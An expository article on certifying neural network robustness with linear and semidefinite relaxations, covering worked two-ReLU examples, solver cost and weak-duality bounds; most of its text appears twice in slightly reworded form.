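# Fast approximate solvers for convex relaxations in neural network robustness certification

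## Certifying a classifier by solving a convex relaxation

Neural network robustness certification is the task of proving that no change to a given input, up to a stated small size, alters the class that a neural network assigns to it. The proof, called a certificate, covers every permitted change, whereas testing covers only the changes someone has tried. Exact proofs are feasible only for fairly small networks. Most methods therefore solve a convex relaxation, an easier optimisation problem in which every local optimum is also a global one. The relaxation is designed so that the method may fail to certify a robust input but never certifies a vulnerable one. The most accurate relaxations in practical use are semidefinite programs, which general-purpose software can solve only for small networks, so researchers have developed approximate solvers specifically for certification.

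Changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a classifier fail. Researchers wanted proofs of robustness because many published defences against such attacks did not last. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, recall that attackers broke one defence within five days and, in one later paper, seven defences from a single 2018 conference. A proof needs a precise property to prove, and robustness can be stated precisely. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that it is easy to state mathematically that a slightly altered picture should keep its label, but hopelessly hard to define which pictures show a dog.

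### The verification problem

A feed-forward classifier is a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector. Every layer except the last then applies an activation function to each entry of the result. Here the activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

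The permitted inputs form a ball of radius ε around the original input. The l-infinity ball is a box, in which every coordinate may move by up to ε, so an attacker may brighten or darken each pixel a little. The l2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. The two shapes differ more as the dimension grows. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, note that the corners of the smallest box around an l2 ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

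For each wrong class, the verification problem is then:

maximise (wrong logit − right logit) over all inputs in the ball.

If the maximum is below zero for every wrong class, no permitted change can alter the answer, and the input has its certificate.

The ReLUs make this hard. If we fix whether each ReLU is on (z at least 0) or off, the network is linear on the inputs that produce this pattern, and the maximisation over them is easy. But k undecided ReLUs have 2ᵏ patterns. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in an earlier proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether some permitted input produces an output in a given set. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time polynomial in its size. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer and one output. *Robustness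 Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the certifier's version of the question, whether a ReLU network is robust in the l-infinity norm, is co-NP-complete, which means that deciding whether the network is not robust is NP-complete. Exact solvers can also be slow in practice. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, mention that one such solver, Reluplex, can take several hours on one input to a network with 300 neurons.

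### Bounds from an easier problem

A certificate only requires a proven upper bound on the maximum that is below zero. One way to get an upper bound is to maximise over a larger set, since enlarging the set cannot lower the maximum. A convex relaxation uses a larger set that is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, because linear functions are comparatively easy to maximise over convex sets.

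A verifier that works this way is sound, meaning it never declares an unsafe input safe, but it may fail to decide. If the relaxed maximum is above zero, the network may be fragile or the relaxation may be too loose, and the maximum alone is not enough to tell which. The relaxation gap is the difference between the true optimum and the exact optimum of the relaxation. Even an exact solver cannot remove this gap, because it comes from the relaxation itself.

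The simplest substitute is a linear program, which maximises a linear function of some variables subject to linear inequalities. An example is to maximise a + b subject to a + 2b ≤ 4 and 2a + b ≤ 5. The point a = 2, b = 1 satisfies both inequalities and gives 3, so the maximum is at least 3. Adding the two inequalities and dividing by three gives a + b ≤ 3, so the maximum is exactly 3. The original problem is called the primal. The dual is the problem of finding the multipliers for the inequalities (here one third and one third) that give the smallest upper bound. A feasible point of the primal gives only a lower bound on the maximum. Certification needs an upper bound, and one that comes from a feasible point of the dual is called a dual bound.

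A semidefinite program is a linear program whose variable is a symmetric matrix X, with one extra condition: X must be positive semidefinite, which means that it has no negative eigenvalues. An equivalent condition is that cᵀXc ≥ 0 for every vector c. Majumdar, Hall and Ahmadi (2019), in *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming*, state the standard form as a minimisation. Turned into a maximisation, the pair reads:

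primal: maximise Tr(CX) subject to Tr(AᵢX) = bᵢ for i = 1, …, m, with X positive semidefinite;

dual: minimise b₁y₁ + … + bₘyₘ subject to y₁A₁ + … + yₘAₘ − C being positive semidefinite.

Here Tr(CX) is the sum of the entrywise products of C and X, which is a general linear function of the entries of X. The dual value minus the primal value equals Tr(SX), where S is the matrix in the dual constraint. This trace is never negative because S and X are both positive semidefinite, so every feasible y gives an upper bound on the primal value. Linear programs are the special case in which all the matrices are diagonal.

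### The triangle around one ReLU

The linear relaxation handles each ReLU on its own. Write z for the number that enters a ReLU and x for the number that leaves it, and suppose that z is known to lie between l and u. If l is at least 0 then x = z throughout, and if u is at most 0 then x = 0 throughout; neither case needs any relaxing. In the remaining case the graph of x against z is a bent line through (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains it is the triangle with those corners, and its sides are

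x ≥ 0,  x ≥ z,  x ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle's third side is the chord joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Salman and colleagues credit the formula to a 2017 paper by Ehlers and note that no convex relaxation of a single ReLU is tighter. Replacing every ReLU with its triangle turns the verification problem over an l-infinity ball into a linear program.

For the first layer, l and u can be computed from the ball by interval arithmetic. The lower bound l multiplies each weight by the end of its input interval that makes z smallest, and the upper bound u uses the end that makes z largest. The same calculation works for deeper layers, but the intervals get wider, which makes the triangles larger.

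### Products and a positive semidefinite matrix

Raghunathan and colleagues started from a different description of the ReLU. The equation x = ReLU(z) holds exactly when

x ≥ 0,  x ≥ z,  x(x − z) = 0.

The equation forces x to equal either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. This formulation is still exact, and the difficulty is in the quadratic product x(x − z). The bounds l ≤ x ≤ u on a neuron can also be written as a quadratic constraint, (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, or equivalently x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

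The next step, called lifting, puts the number 1 and all the network's neuron values, including its inputs, into one vector v and forms the matrix X = vvᵀ of their pairwise products. Every constraint above is linear in the entries of X. A matrix of this form is always positive semidefinite and has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The rank condition is the only remaining non-convex constraint. Dropping it while keeping positive semidefiniteness gives the semidefinite relaxation. In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) identify this as an instance of Shor's relaxation, a general recipe for quadratic problems, and note that the number of unknowns now grows with the square of the network's size.

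After the rank condition is dropped, X must still be positive semidefinite, which means that cᵀXc ≥ 0 for every vector c. Expanding the square of the linear combination cᵀv and replacing each product of neuron values with the corresponding entry of X gives cᵀXc. The condition therefore requires every such square to be non-negative, including squares of combinations that mix neurons from anywhere in the network. The triangle relaxation has no comparable constraint, since each triangle involves only one neuron and its own input.

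### Two ReLUs by hand

A small example shows the difference. Raghunathan and colleagues use the same pair of ReLUs for their comparison. Let x₁ and x₂ be inputs between −1 and 1, and let

x₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  x₄ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose the wrong class has logit x₃ + x₄ and the right class has a constant logit of 2.5. The input is then safe if the largest possible value of x₃ + x₄ is below 2.5.

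The true maximum is 2. If both ReLUs are on, the sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, again at most 2.

In the triangle relaxation, each ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the chords give x₃ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and x₄ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding them gives x₃ + x₄ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The relaxation attains this value at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = x₄ = 1.5. This point lies inside both triangles, although no real input produces it. The optimum is therefore 3, which is above 2.5, so the verifier cannot decide.

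For the semidefinite relaxation, write z₃ = x₁ + x₂ and pick any positive number t. The square (2x₃ − z₃ − t)² is non-negative. Expand it, use x₃² = x₃z₃ to cancel two of the terms, and rearrange:

x₃ ≤ z₃/2 + (z₃² + t²)/(4t).

The same holds for x₄ with z₄ = x₁ − x₂. Now add the two. The linear parts sum to x₁. The squares sum to z₃² + z₄² = 2x₁² + 2x₂², which is at most 4. Hence

x₃ + x₄ ≤ 1 + 1/t + t/2.

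The right-hand side is smallest at t = √2, where it equals 1 + √2, about 2.41. Each step used only the lifted constraints and the fact that squares are non-negative, so the bound holds for the semidefinite relaxation as well as for the real network. (The step x₁ ≤ 1 also comes from a square, (1 − x₁)² ≥ 0, together with x₁² ≤ 1.)

The relaxation reaches this value. To construct a solution that does so, we assign a vector in the plane to the constant 1 and to each neuron, and let the entries of X be the dot products of these vectors, which makes X positive semidefinite. The constant and x₁ both get (1, 0), x₂ gets (0, 1), and x₃ and x₄ get ((1 + √2)/2, ½) and ((1 + √2)/2, −½). All the constraints hold and the objective is 1 + √2. In this solution x₂ has the value 0 while its square has the value 1, which is impossible for a real number but allowed here because the relaxation drops the rank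 condition.

The threshold of 2.5 can therefore be proved with the semidefinite relaxation but not with the triangle relaxation. The triangle relaxation is too loose because it allows both ReLU inputs to reach their maximum absolute value of 2 at the same time. The actual inputs always satisfy z₃² + z₄² ≤ 4, so they cannot both be that large, and the semidefinite relaxation includes this joint constraint.

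In the l2 version of the example, the permitted inputs form the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 instead of a square. The same calculation gives 1 + 1/(2t) + t/2, which equals the exact answer, 2, when t = 1.

| Permitted inputs | True maximum | Triangle relaxation | Semidefinite relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square (l-infinity ball, radius 1) | 2 | 3 | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 |
| Disc (l2 ball, radius 1) | 2 | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 | 2 |

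A Euclidean ball is a quadratic constraint, so the lifted problem can represent it exactly, whereas the triangle relaxation has to start from lower and upper bounds on each ReLU's input.

For a single ReLU in isolation, however, the triangle is tighter than the semidefinite relaxation, as Raghunathan and colleagues remark. If z ranges from −1 to 3, then at z = 0, where the true output is 0, the triangle allows x up to 0.75, while the semidefinite constraints allow x up to √3/2, about 0.87. Later formulations add the chord to the semidefinite program as a linear constraint for each neuron.

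On trained networks the difference can be large. Raghunathan and colleagues tested 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. One network was verification-agnostic, meaning that it was trained against attacks but not to be easier to verify. The semidefinite relaxation gave it a verified accuracy of 82 per cent, which is the share of images that the network classified correctly and the verifier certified. The network correctly classified 91 per cent of images under a gradient-based attack, which is an upper limit on any verified accuracy. The linear relaxation certified no images, probably in part because the layer bounds were computed with crude interval arithmetic. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues,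 2020) later reported 26.6 per cent for a linear relaxation on the same network, still far below the semidefinite result. The gap nearly closed on a network trained to be certified by the linear relaxation, where the linear relaxation certified 78 per cent of images and the semidefinite relaxation 80 per cent.

### Why general-purpose solvers stop early

The standard general-purpose algorithm for semidefinite programs is the interior-point method. It moves through the inside of the feasible set towards the optimum, solving a large system of linear equations at every step. It needs few steps and gives accurate answers, but each step takes a lot of computation. For an n × n matrix and m constraints, one step takes on the order of n³m + n²m² + m³ time and n² + m² memory, according to *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (Zheng, Fantuzzi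 and Papachristodoulou, 2021). The paper adds that most established solvers cannot handle n beyond a few hundred with m beyond a few thousand on a regular computer.

If m grows like n², those expressions become n⁶ for time and n⁴ for memory, which are the figures Dathathri and colleagues give for verifying a network with n neurons. Doubling the number of neurons then multiplies the time by 64 and the memory by 16. For a network with 10,000 activations (neuron values), they estimate that verification needs roughly 10 petabytes of memory. This matches storing 10,000⁴ = 10¹⁶ numbers at one byte each, and double precision would take eight times as much.

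I would not want a reader to treat the sixth power as a law of nature.

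## Certifying a classifier by solving a convex relaxation

Neural network robustness certification is the task of proving that no change to a given input, up to a stated size, alters the class that a neural network assigns to it. The proof, called a certificate, covers every permitted change, including those that testing might miss. Exact proofs are feasible only for fairly small networks. Most methods therefore replace the exact problem with a convex optimisation problem, in which every local optimum is also a global one. They choose the replacement so that it may fail to certify a robust input but never certifies one that isn't robust. The most accurate replacements in practical use are semidefinite programs, but general-purpose software can solve these only for small networks, so researchers have developed approximate solvers specifically for certification.

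Changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a classifier fail. Researchers began to seek proofs of robustness because many published defences against such attacks did not last. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, recall that attackers broke one defence within five days and that one paper broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference. A proof needs a precisely stated property. Robustness is easy to state mathematically because it requires only that a slightly altered picture keep its label, whereas Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that it is extremely hard to define mathematically which pictures show a dog.

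### The verification problem

A feed-forward classifier is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector. Every layer except the last then applies an activation function to each entry z of the result. The activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

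The permitted changes form a ball of radius ε around the original input. The l-infinity ball is a box in which each coordinate may move by up to ε independently, so an attacker may brighten or darken every pixel a little. The l2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. The difference between the two balls grows with dimension. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, note that the corners of the smallest box around an l2 ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

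For each wrong class, the verification problem is then:

maximise (wrong logit − right logit) over all inputs in the ball.

If the maximum is below zero for every wrong class, no permitted change can alter the answer, and the input has its certificate.

The ReLUs make this maximisation hard. If every ReLU is fixed as either on (z at least 0) or off, the network is linear on the inputs that produce that pattern, and the maximisation is easy. But k undecided ReLUs have 2ᵏ patterns. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in an earlier proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether some permitted input leads to a given set of outputs, and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer and one output. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time polynomial in its size. *Robustness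 Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the certifier's version of the question, whether a ReLU network is robust in the l-infinity norm, is co-NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm is known for it either. In practice, an exact solver called Reluplex can take several hours on one input to a network with 300 neurons, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) mention in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

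### Bounds from an easier problem

A provable upper bound on the maximum is enough for a certificate if the bound is below zero, so the exact maximum is not needed. One way to get an upper bound is to enlarge the set being maximised over, since the maximum over the larger set is at least as large. A convex relaxation enlarges it to a convex set, which contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Linear functions are comparatively easy to maximise over such sets.

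A verifier that works this way is sound, meaning it never declares an unsafe input safe, but it may fail to decide. If the relaxed maximum is above zero, the network may not be robust or the relaxation may be too loose, and we can't tell which from the maximum alone. The difference between the true optimum and the exact optimum of the relaxation is called the relaxation gap. Even an exact solver cannot remove this gap, because it comes from the relaxation itself.

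The simplest substitute is a linear program, which maximises a linear function of some variables subject to linear inequalities. For example, the problem might be to maximise a + b subject to a + 2b ≤ 4 and 2a + b ≤ 5. The point a = 2, b = 1 satisfies both inequalities and gives 3, so the maximum is at least 3. Multiplying each inequality by one third and adding the results gives a + b ≤ 3, so the maximum is exactly 3. The original problem is called the primal, and the problem of finding the multipliers that give the smallest upper bound is called the dual. A feasible point of the primal gives a lower bound on the maximum, while certification needs an upper bound. Any feasible point of the dual provides one, called a dual bound.

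A semidefinite program also has a linear objective and linear constraints, but its variable is a symmetric matrix X, and X must be positive semidefinite, which means that it has no negative eigenvalues. An equivalent condition is that cᵀXc ≥ 0 for every vector c. Majumdar, Hall and Ahmadi (2019), in *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming*, state the standard form as a minimisation. Turned into a maximisation, the pair reads:

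primal: maximise Tr(CX) subject to Tr(AᵢX) = bᵢ for i = 1, …, m, with X positive semidefinite;

dual: minimise b₁y₁ + … + bₘyₘ subject to y₁A₁ + … + yₘAₘ − C being positive semidefinite.

Tr(CX) is the sum of the entrywise products of C and X, which is a general linear function of the entries of X. The dual value minus the primal value equals Tr(SX), where S is the matrix in the dual constraint. Both S and X are positive semidefinite, so Tr(SX) is never negative and every feasible y gives a valid upper bound. Linear programs are the special case in which all the matrices are diagonal.

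### The triangle around one ReLU

The linear relaxation handles each ReLU on its own. Write z for the number that enters a ReLU and x for the number that leaves it, and suppose that z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0 then x = z throughout, and if u is at most 0 then x = 0 throughout; neither case needs any relaxing. Otherwise the graph of x against z is a bent line through (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains it is the triangle with those corners, and its sides are

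x ≥ 0,  x ≥ z,  x ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last of these is the chord joining the two ends of the graph. Salman and colleagues credit the formula to a 2017 paper by Ehlers and note that no convex relaxation of a single ReLU is tighter. Replacing every ReLU with its triangle turns the verification problem over an l-infinity ball into a linear program.

For the first layer, l and u can be computed from the ball by interval arithmetic, which multiplies each weight by whichever end of the input interval makes z smallest (for l) or largest (for u). The same calculation works for deeper layers, but the intervals get wider, which makes the triangles larger.

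### Products and a positive semidefinite matrix

Raghunathan and colleagues started from a different description of the ReLU. The equation x = ReLU(z) holds exactly when

x ≥ 0,  x ≥ z,  x(x − z) = 0.

The equation forces x to equal either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. This description is still exact, but the difficulty is now in the product x(x − z), which is quadratic. The bounds l ≤ x ≤ u on a neuron can also be written as the quadratic constraint (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, or x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

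The next step, called lifting, collects the number 1 and all the network's neuron values, inputs included, into one long vector v and forms the matrix X = vvᵀ of all their products. Every constraint above is linear in the entries of X. A matrix of this form is always positive semidefinite and has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The rank condition is the only remaining non-convex constraint. Dropping it while keeping positive semidefiniteness gives the semidefinite relaxation. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, identify this as an instance of Shor's relaxation, a general recipe for quadratic problems, and note the drawback that the number of unknowns now grows with the square of the network's size.

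Dropping the rank condition leaves the requirement that X be positive semidefinite, which means that cᵀXc ≥ 0 for every vector c. The quantity cᵀXc is the square (cᵀv)² with each product of entries of v replaced by the corresponding entry of X. The condition therefore requires the square of every linear combination of neuron values to be non-negative after this replacement. These combinations can include neurons from anywhere in the network. The triangle relaxation has no such constraint, since each triangle involves only one neuron and its own input.

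### Two ReLUs by hand

A small example, which Raghunathan and colleagues also use, shows the difference. Let x₁ and x₂ be inputs between −1 and 1, and let

x₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  x₄ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose the wrong class has logit x₃ + x₄ and the right class has a constant logit of 2.5. The input is then safe if x₃ + x₄ never reaches 2.5, so we need to know how large the sum can be.

The true maximum is 2. If both ReLUs are on, the sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, again at most 2.

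The input to each ReLU ranges from −2 to 2, so the chords in the triangle relaxation give x₃ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and x₄ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding them gives x₃ + x₄ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The relaxation reaches 3 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = x₄ = 1.5, which is in both triangles even though no real input produces it. The verifier cannot decide because this optimum is above 2.5.

For the semidefinite relaxation, write z₃ = x₁ + x₂ and pick any positive number t. The square (2x₃ − z₃ − t)² is non-negative. Expand it, use x₃² = x₃z₃ to cancel two of the terms, and rearrange:

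x₃ ≤ z₃/2 + (z₃² + t²)/(4t).

The same holds for x₄ with z₄ = x₁ − x₂. Now add the two. The linear parts sum to x₁. The squares sum to z₃² + z₄² = 2x₁² + 2x₂², which is at most 4. Hence

x₃ + x₄ ≤ 1 + 1/t + t/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √2, where it equals 1 + √2, about 2.41. Each step used only the lifted constraints and the fact that squares are non-negative, so the bound holds for the semidefinite relaxation as well as for the real network. (The step x₁ ≤ 1 also comes from a square, (1 − x₁)² ≥ 0, together with x₁² ≤ 1.)

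The relaxation reaches this value. Suppose we assign a vector in the plane to the constant 1 and to each neuron, and the entries of X are the dot products of these vectors. A matrix built this way is always positive semidefinite. The constant and x₁ both get the vector (1, 0), x₂ gets (0, 1), and x₃ and x₄ get ((1 + √2)/2, ½) and ((1 + √2)/2, −½). All the constraints hold and the objective is 1 + √2. In this solution x₂ has the value 0 while its square has the value 1, which is impossible for a real number, but the relaxation allows it because it drops the rank condition.

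We can therefore prove the threshold of 2.5 with the semidefinite relaxation but not with the triangle relaxation. Taken alone, each ReLU can receive an input as large as 2 in absolute value, and the triangle relaxation allows both inputs their full range at the same time. But z₃² + z₄² never exceeds 4, so the inputs cannot both be at the extreme, and the semidefinite relaxation includes this joint limit.

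In the l2 version of the example, the permitted inputs form the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 instead of the square. The same calculation gives 1 + 1/(2t) + t/2, which equals the exact answer, 2, at t = 1.

| Permitted inputs | True maximum | Triangle relaxation | Semidefinite relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square (l-infinity ball, radius 1) | 2 | 3 | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 |
| Disc (l2 ball, radius 1) | 2 | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 | 2 |

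A Euclidean ball is itself a quadratic constraint, so it passes into the lifted problem directly, whereas the triangles have to start from intervals.

For a single ReLU in isolation, however, the triangle relaxation is tighter than the semidefinite one, as Raghunathan and colleagues remark. If the input z ranges from −1 to 3, then at z = 0, where the true output is 0, the triangle allows an output x of up to 0.75, while the semidefinite constraints allow up to √3/2, about 0.87. Later formulations add the chord, the triangle's upper edge, to the semidefinite program as one more linear constraint per neuron.

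On trained networks, the semidefinite relaxation can certify far more images than the linear one. Raghunathan and colleagues tested 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. One network was verification-agnostic, meaning that it was trained against attacks but not to be easier to verify. On this network, the semidefinite relaxation gave a verified accuracy (the share of images both classified correctly and certified) of 82 per cent, while the linear relaxation certified no images. The attack bound, which is the share of images that survived a gradient-based attack and so an upper limit on verified accuracy, was 91 per cent. The linear relaxation's zero is probably due partly to the crude interval arithmetic used for the layer bounds, since *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient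 semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) later reported 26.6 per cent for a linear relaxation on the same network, still far below 82. The gap nearly disappeared on a network trained with the linear relaxation in mind, where the linear relaxation certified 78 per cent of images and the semidefinite one 80 per cent.

### Why general-purpose solvers stop early

The standard general-purpose algorithm for semidefinite programs is the interior-point method. It moves through the inside of the feasible set towards the optimum, solving a large system of linear equations at each step. It needs few steps and gives accurate answers, but each step takes a lot of time and memory. In *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization*, Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou (2021) report that, for an n × n matrix and m constraints,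 one step takes time of order n³m + n²m² + m³ and memory of order n² + m². They say that most established solvers running on a regular computer cannot handle problems where n exceeds a few hundred and m exceeds a few thousand.

If m grows like n², those expressions become n⁶ for time and n⁴ for memory. Dathathri and colleagues give these figures for verification, where n is the number of neurons. Doubling the number of neurons then multiplies the time by 64 and the memory by 16. For a network with 10,000 activations (neuron values), they estimate that verification would need roughly 10 petabytes of memory. This matches storing 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, numbers at one byte each. Double precision would take eight times as much.

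The sixth power is a worst case, and papers give different exponents. *Modified Interior-Point Method for Large-and-Sparse Low-Rank Semidefinite Programs* (2017) traces it to factoring a dense m × m matrix. The relaxation above has only a handful of constraints per neuron, so m grows like n, and the formula of Zheng and colleagues would then give n⁴ time and n² memory, provided that the modelling software passes the problem to the solver in that form. Chiu and Zhang (2024), in *Well-conditioned Primal-Dual Interior-point Method for Accurate Low-rank Semidefinite Programming*, reach n³ time and n² memory per step by exploiting low-rank solutions, and Zhang and colleagues quote n³ for interior-point methods generally. Even n⁴ is slow. At n = 10,000 it amounts to 10¹⁶ operations, so a single step for one image and one wrong class would take close to three hours on a machine that performs a trillion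 operations per second.

The semidefinite relaxation is slow to solve in practice. Raghunathan and colleagues used MOSEK, a commercial interior-point solver, and needed about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, for networks with at most 500 hidden neurons. At that rate, 1,000 test images take about 17 days. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, solved the same relaxation with MOSEK on a 64-core machine. A network with nine layers of 100 neurons took 6,717 seconds per image, and one with nine layers of 200 took 48,817 seconds (about 13.5 hours). These totals include a separate semidefinite program for each wrong class, up to nine per image on MNIST. MOSEK failed on a network for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

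Newer algorithms and hardware have raised the limit but not removed it. Chiu and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that semidefinite relaxations remain prohibitive for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons. Bound propagation, which passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer and is generally looser, can handle networks with millions of neurons.

### What a tailored solver can exploit

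A general-purpose solver spends much of its computation on accuracy that certification doesn't need, because all that matters is which side of the threshold the bound falls on. In the two-ReLU example the best multiplier is t = √2, but t = 1.5 gives a bound of 2.417, which is already below the threshold of 2.5. This favours first-order methods, which use only gradients or subgradients and take less precise steps that need little computation, provided they return a valid bound.

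The matrix's constraints also link each layer only to the next, through the network's weights. Dathathri and colleagues observed that a solver does not need to store the matrix explicitly. Multiplying the dual matrix by a vector takes about as much computation as a few forward and backward passes through the network, which training already performs and graphics processors do quickly. Memory use then grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

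Certification also involves solving many similar programs. For one image, the programs for the different wrong classes share every constraint and differ only in the objective. Across images, the weights stay the same and only the bounds on the neurons change. Raghunathan and colleagues found that without bound constraints at intermediate layers, their relaxation left more than 90 per cent of images uncertified. Computing such bounds by optimisation can add more problems of the same form, and Salman and colleagues warn that there may be millions of them, because practical networks can have millions of neurons. An off-the-shelf solver solves each one from scratch, whereas a purpose-built solver can run many in parallel, reuse multipliers from one to the next, or merge several into a single program.

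## What a solver that stops early can still guarantee

First-order solvers save time by stopping before they reach the optimum, but a certificate still requires a valid bound. If the solver works on the dual problem, weak duality guarantees that every feasible point it passes through gives one, however far that point is from optimal.

### Weak duality

The dual value at a feasible y minus the primal value at a feasible X equals Tr(SX), where S is the matrix y₁A₁ + … + yₘAₘ − C. Weak duality is the fact that this trace is never negative. This holds because X is a sum of matrices vvᵀ, where each v is a scaled eigenvector of X, so Tr(SX) is the sum of the numbers vᵀSv. Each of these is nonnegative because S is positive semidefinite.

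The proof doesn't require y to be optimal, so it holds at any feasible y the solver has reached. Once the dual value drops below zero, the input is certified and further iterations are unnecessary. Dathathri and colleagues give this as their reason for working entirely in the dual.

An approximate primal point cannot be used this way, because its value may be lower than even the network's true maximum. But if a feasible primal point has a positive value, the solver can stop. By weak duality, no dual point of the same relaxation can then reach zero, so only a tighter relaxation could certify the input.

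A problem with two variables is enough to see all of this:

maximise 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² subject to |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1.

The maximum is 5, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. Let M be the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so that the objective is xᵀMx. The dual asks for numbers y₁ and y₂ such that diag(y) − M is positive semidefinite, where diag(y) is the diagonal matrix with entries y₁ and y₂. The bound is y₁ + y₂, because

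y₁ + y₂ ≥ y₁x₁² + y₂x₂² = xᵀMx + xᵀ(diag(y) − M)x ≥ xᵀMx.

At y = (3, 2), the leftover term xᵀ(diag(y) − M)x equals (x₁ − x₂)², which is never negative, and the bound is 5. The relaxation is therefore exact here.

The primal relaxation maximises Tr(MX) over positive semidefinite X with diagonal entries at most 1. The identity matrix is feasible and gives an objective value of 3. If safety required the objective to stay below 4.5, someone who mistook 3 for an upper bound would declare the input safe, although the objective reaches 5.

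### Repairing an infeasible dual point

First-order methods often step outside the feasible set. Suppose a dual solver reaches y = (2, 2). The entries sum to 4, which is a false bound. The matrix diag(y) − M has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 1), and its eigenvalues are (1 ± √5)/2, or about 1.618 and −0.618. Because one eigenvalue is negative, the last inequality in the chain above fails.

Adding the same number to every diagonal entry of a matrix raises every eigenvalue by that number. So adding 0.618 to both y₁ and y₂ raises the smallest eigenvalue to zero, which makes the point feasible.

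| Dual point | Smallest eigenvalue of diag(y) − M | y₁ + y₂ | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | −0.618 | 4 | Infeasible, and the bound is false |
| (2.618, 2.618) | 0 | 5.236 | Feasible, and the bound is valid |
| (3, 2) | 0 | 5 | Feasible and optimal |

If safety required the objective to stay below 5.5, the repaired point would already prove it.

An equal shift rarely gives the tightest repaired bound. Raising y₁ alone by 1 leads from (2, 2) to the optimum, while the equal shift adds 1.236 to the bound. The difference matters more in a large network, because the equal shift raises every diagonal entry. In the formulation of Dathathri and colleagues, the shift adds half the matrix dimension times the magnitude of the negative eigenvalue. With 10,000 activations, an eigenvalue of −0.001 therefore adds about 5 to the bound. By comparison, on one of their networks for CIFAR-10, a set of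 small colour photographs in ten classes, the average gap between the certified upper bound and the best value an attack found was 0.60. A repaired bound is always valid, but it is useful only once the solver has brought the smallest eigenvalue very close to zero. Their algorithm, SDP-FO, therefore minimises the repaired bound directly.

The repair works because every neuron has a known lower and upper bound. After rescaling each neuron to lie between −1 and 1, the diagonal entries of X are at most 1, which limits how much a negative eigenvalue can affect the bound. The multipliers on the ReLU constraints only need to be non-negative, and a solver can enforce that by replacing negative ones with zero. But if an earlier computation produced a wrong neuron bound, the repaired bound can be wrong too.

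### Relaxation gap, solver gap and numerical error

The number a solver returns is the sum of four terms:

true maximum + relaxation gap + solver gap + numerical error.

The solver gap is the difference between the relaxation's exact optimum and the valid bound that the solver's final point gives. The numerical error is the difference between that valid bound and the number the program prints. It includes the effects of rounding, inaccurate eigenvalues and any necessary repair the program skipped.

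In the earlier example with two ReLUs, the true maximum is 2 and the relaxation gap is 0.414. Using the multiplier t = 1.5 instead of √2 adds a solver gap of about 0.002. In the quadratic example, the relaxation gap is zero and the solver gap at the repaired point is 0.236.

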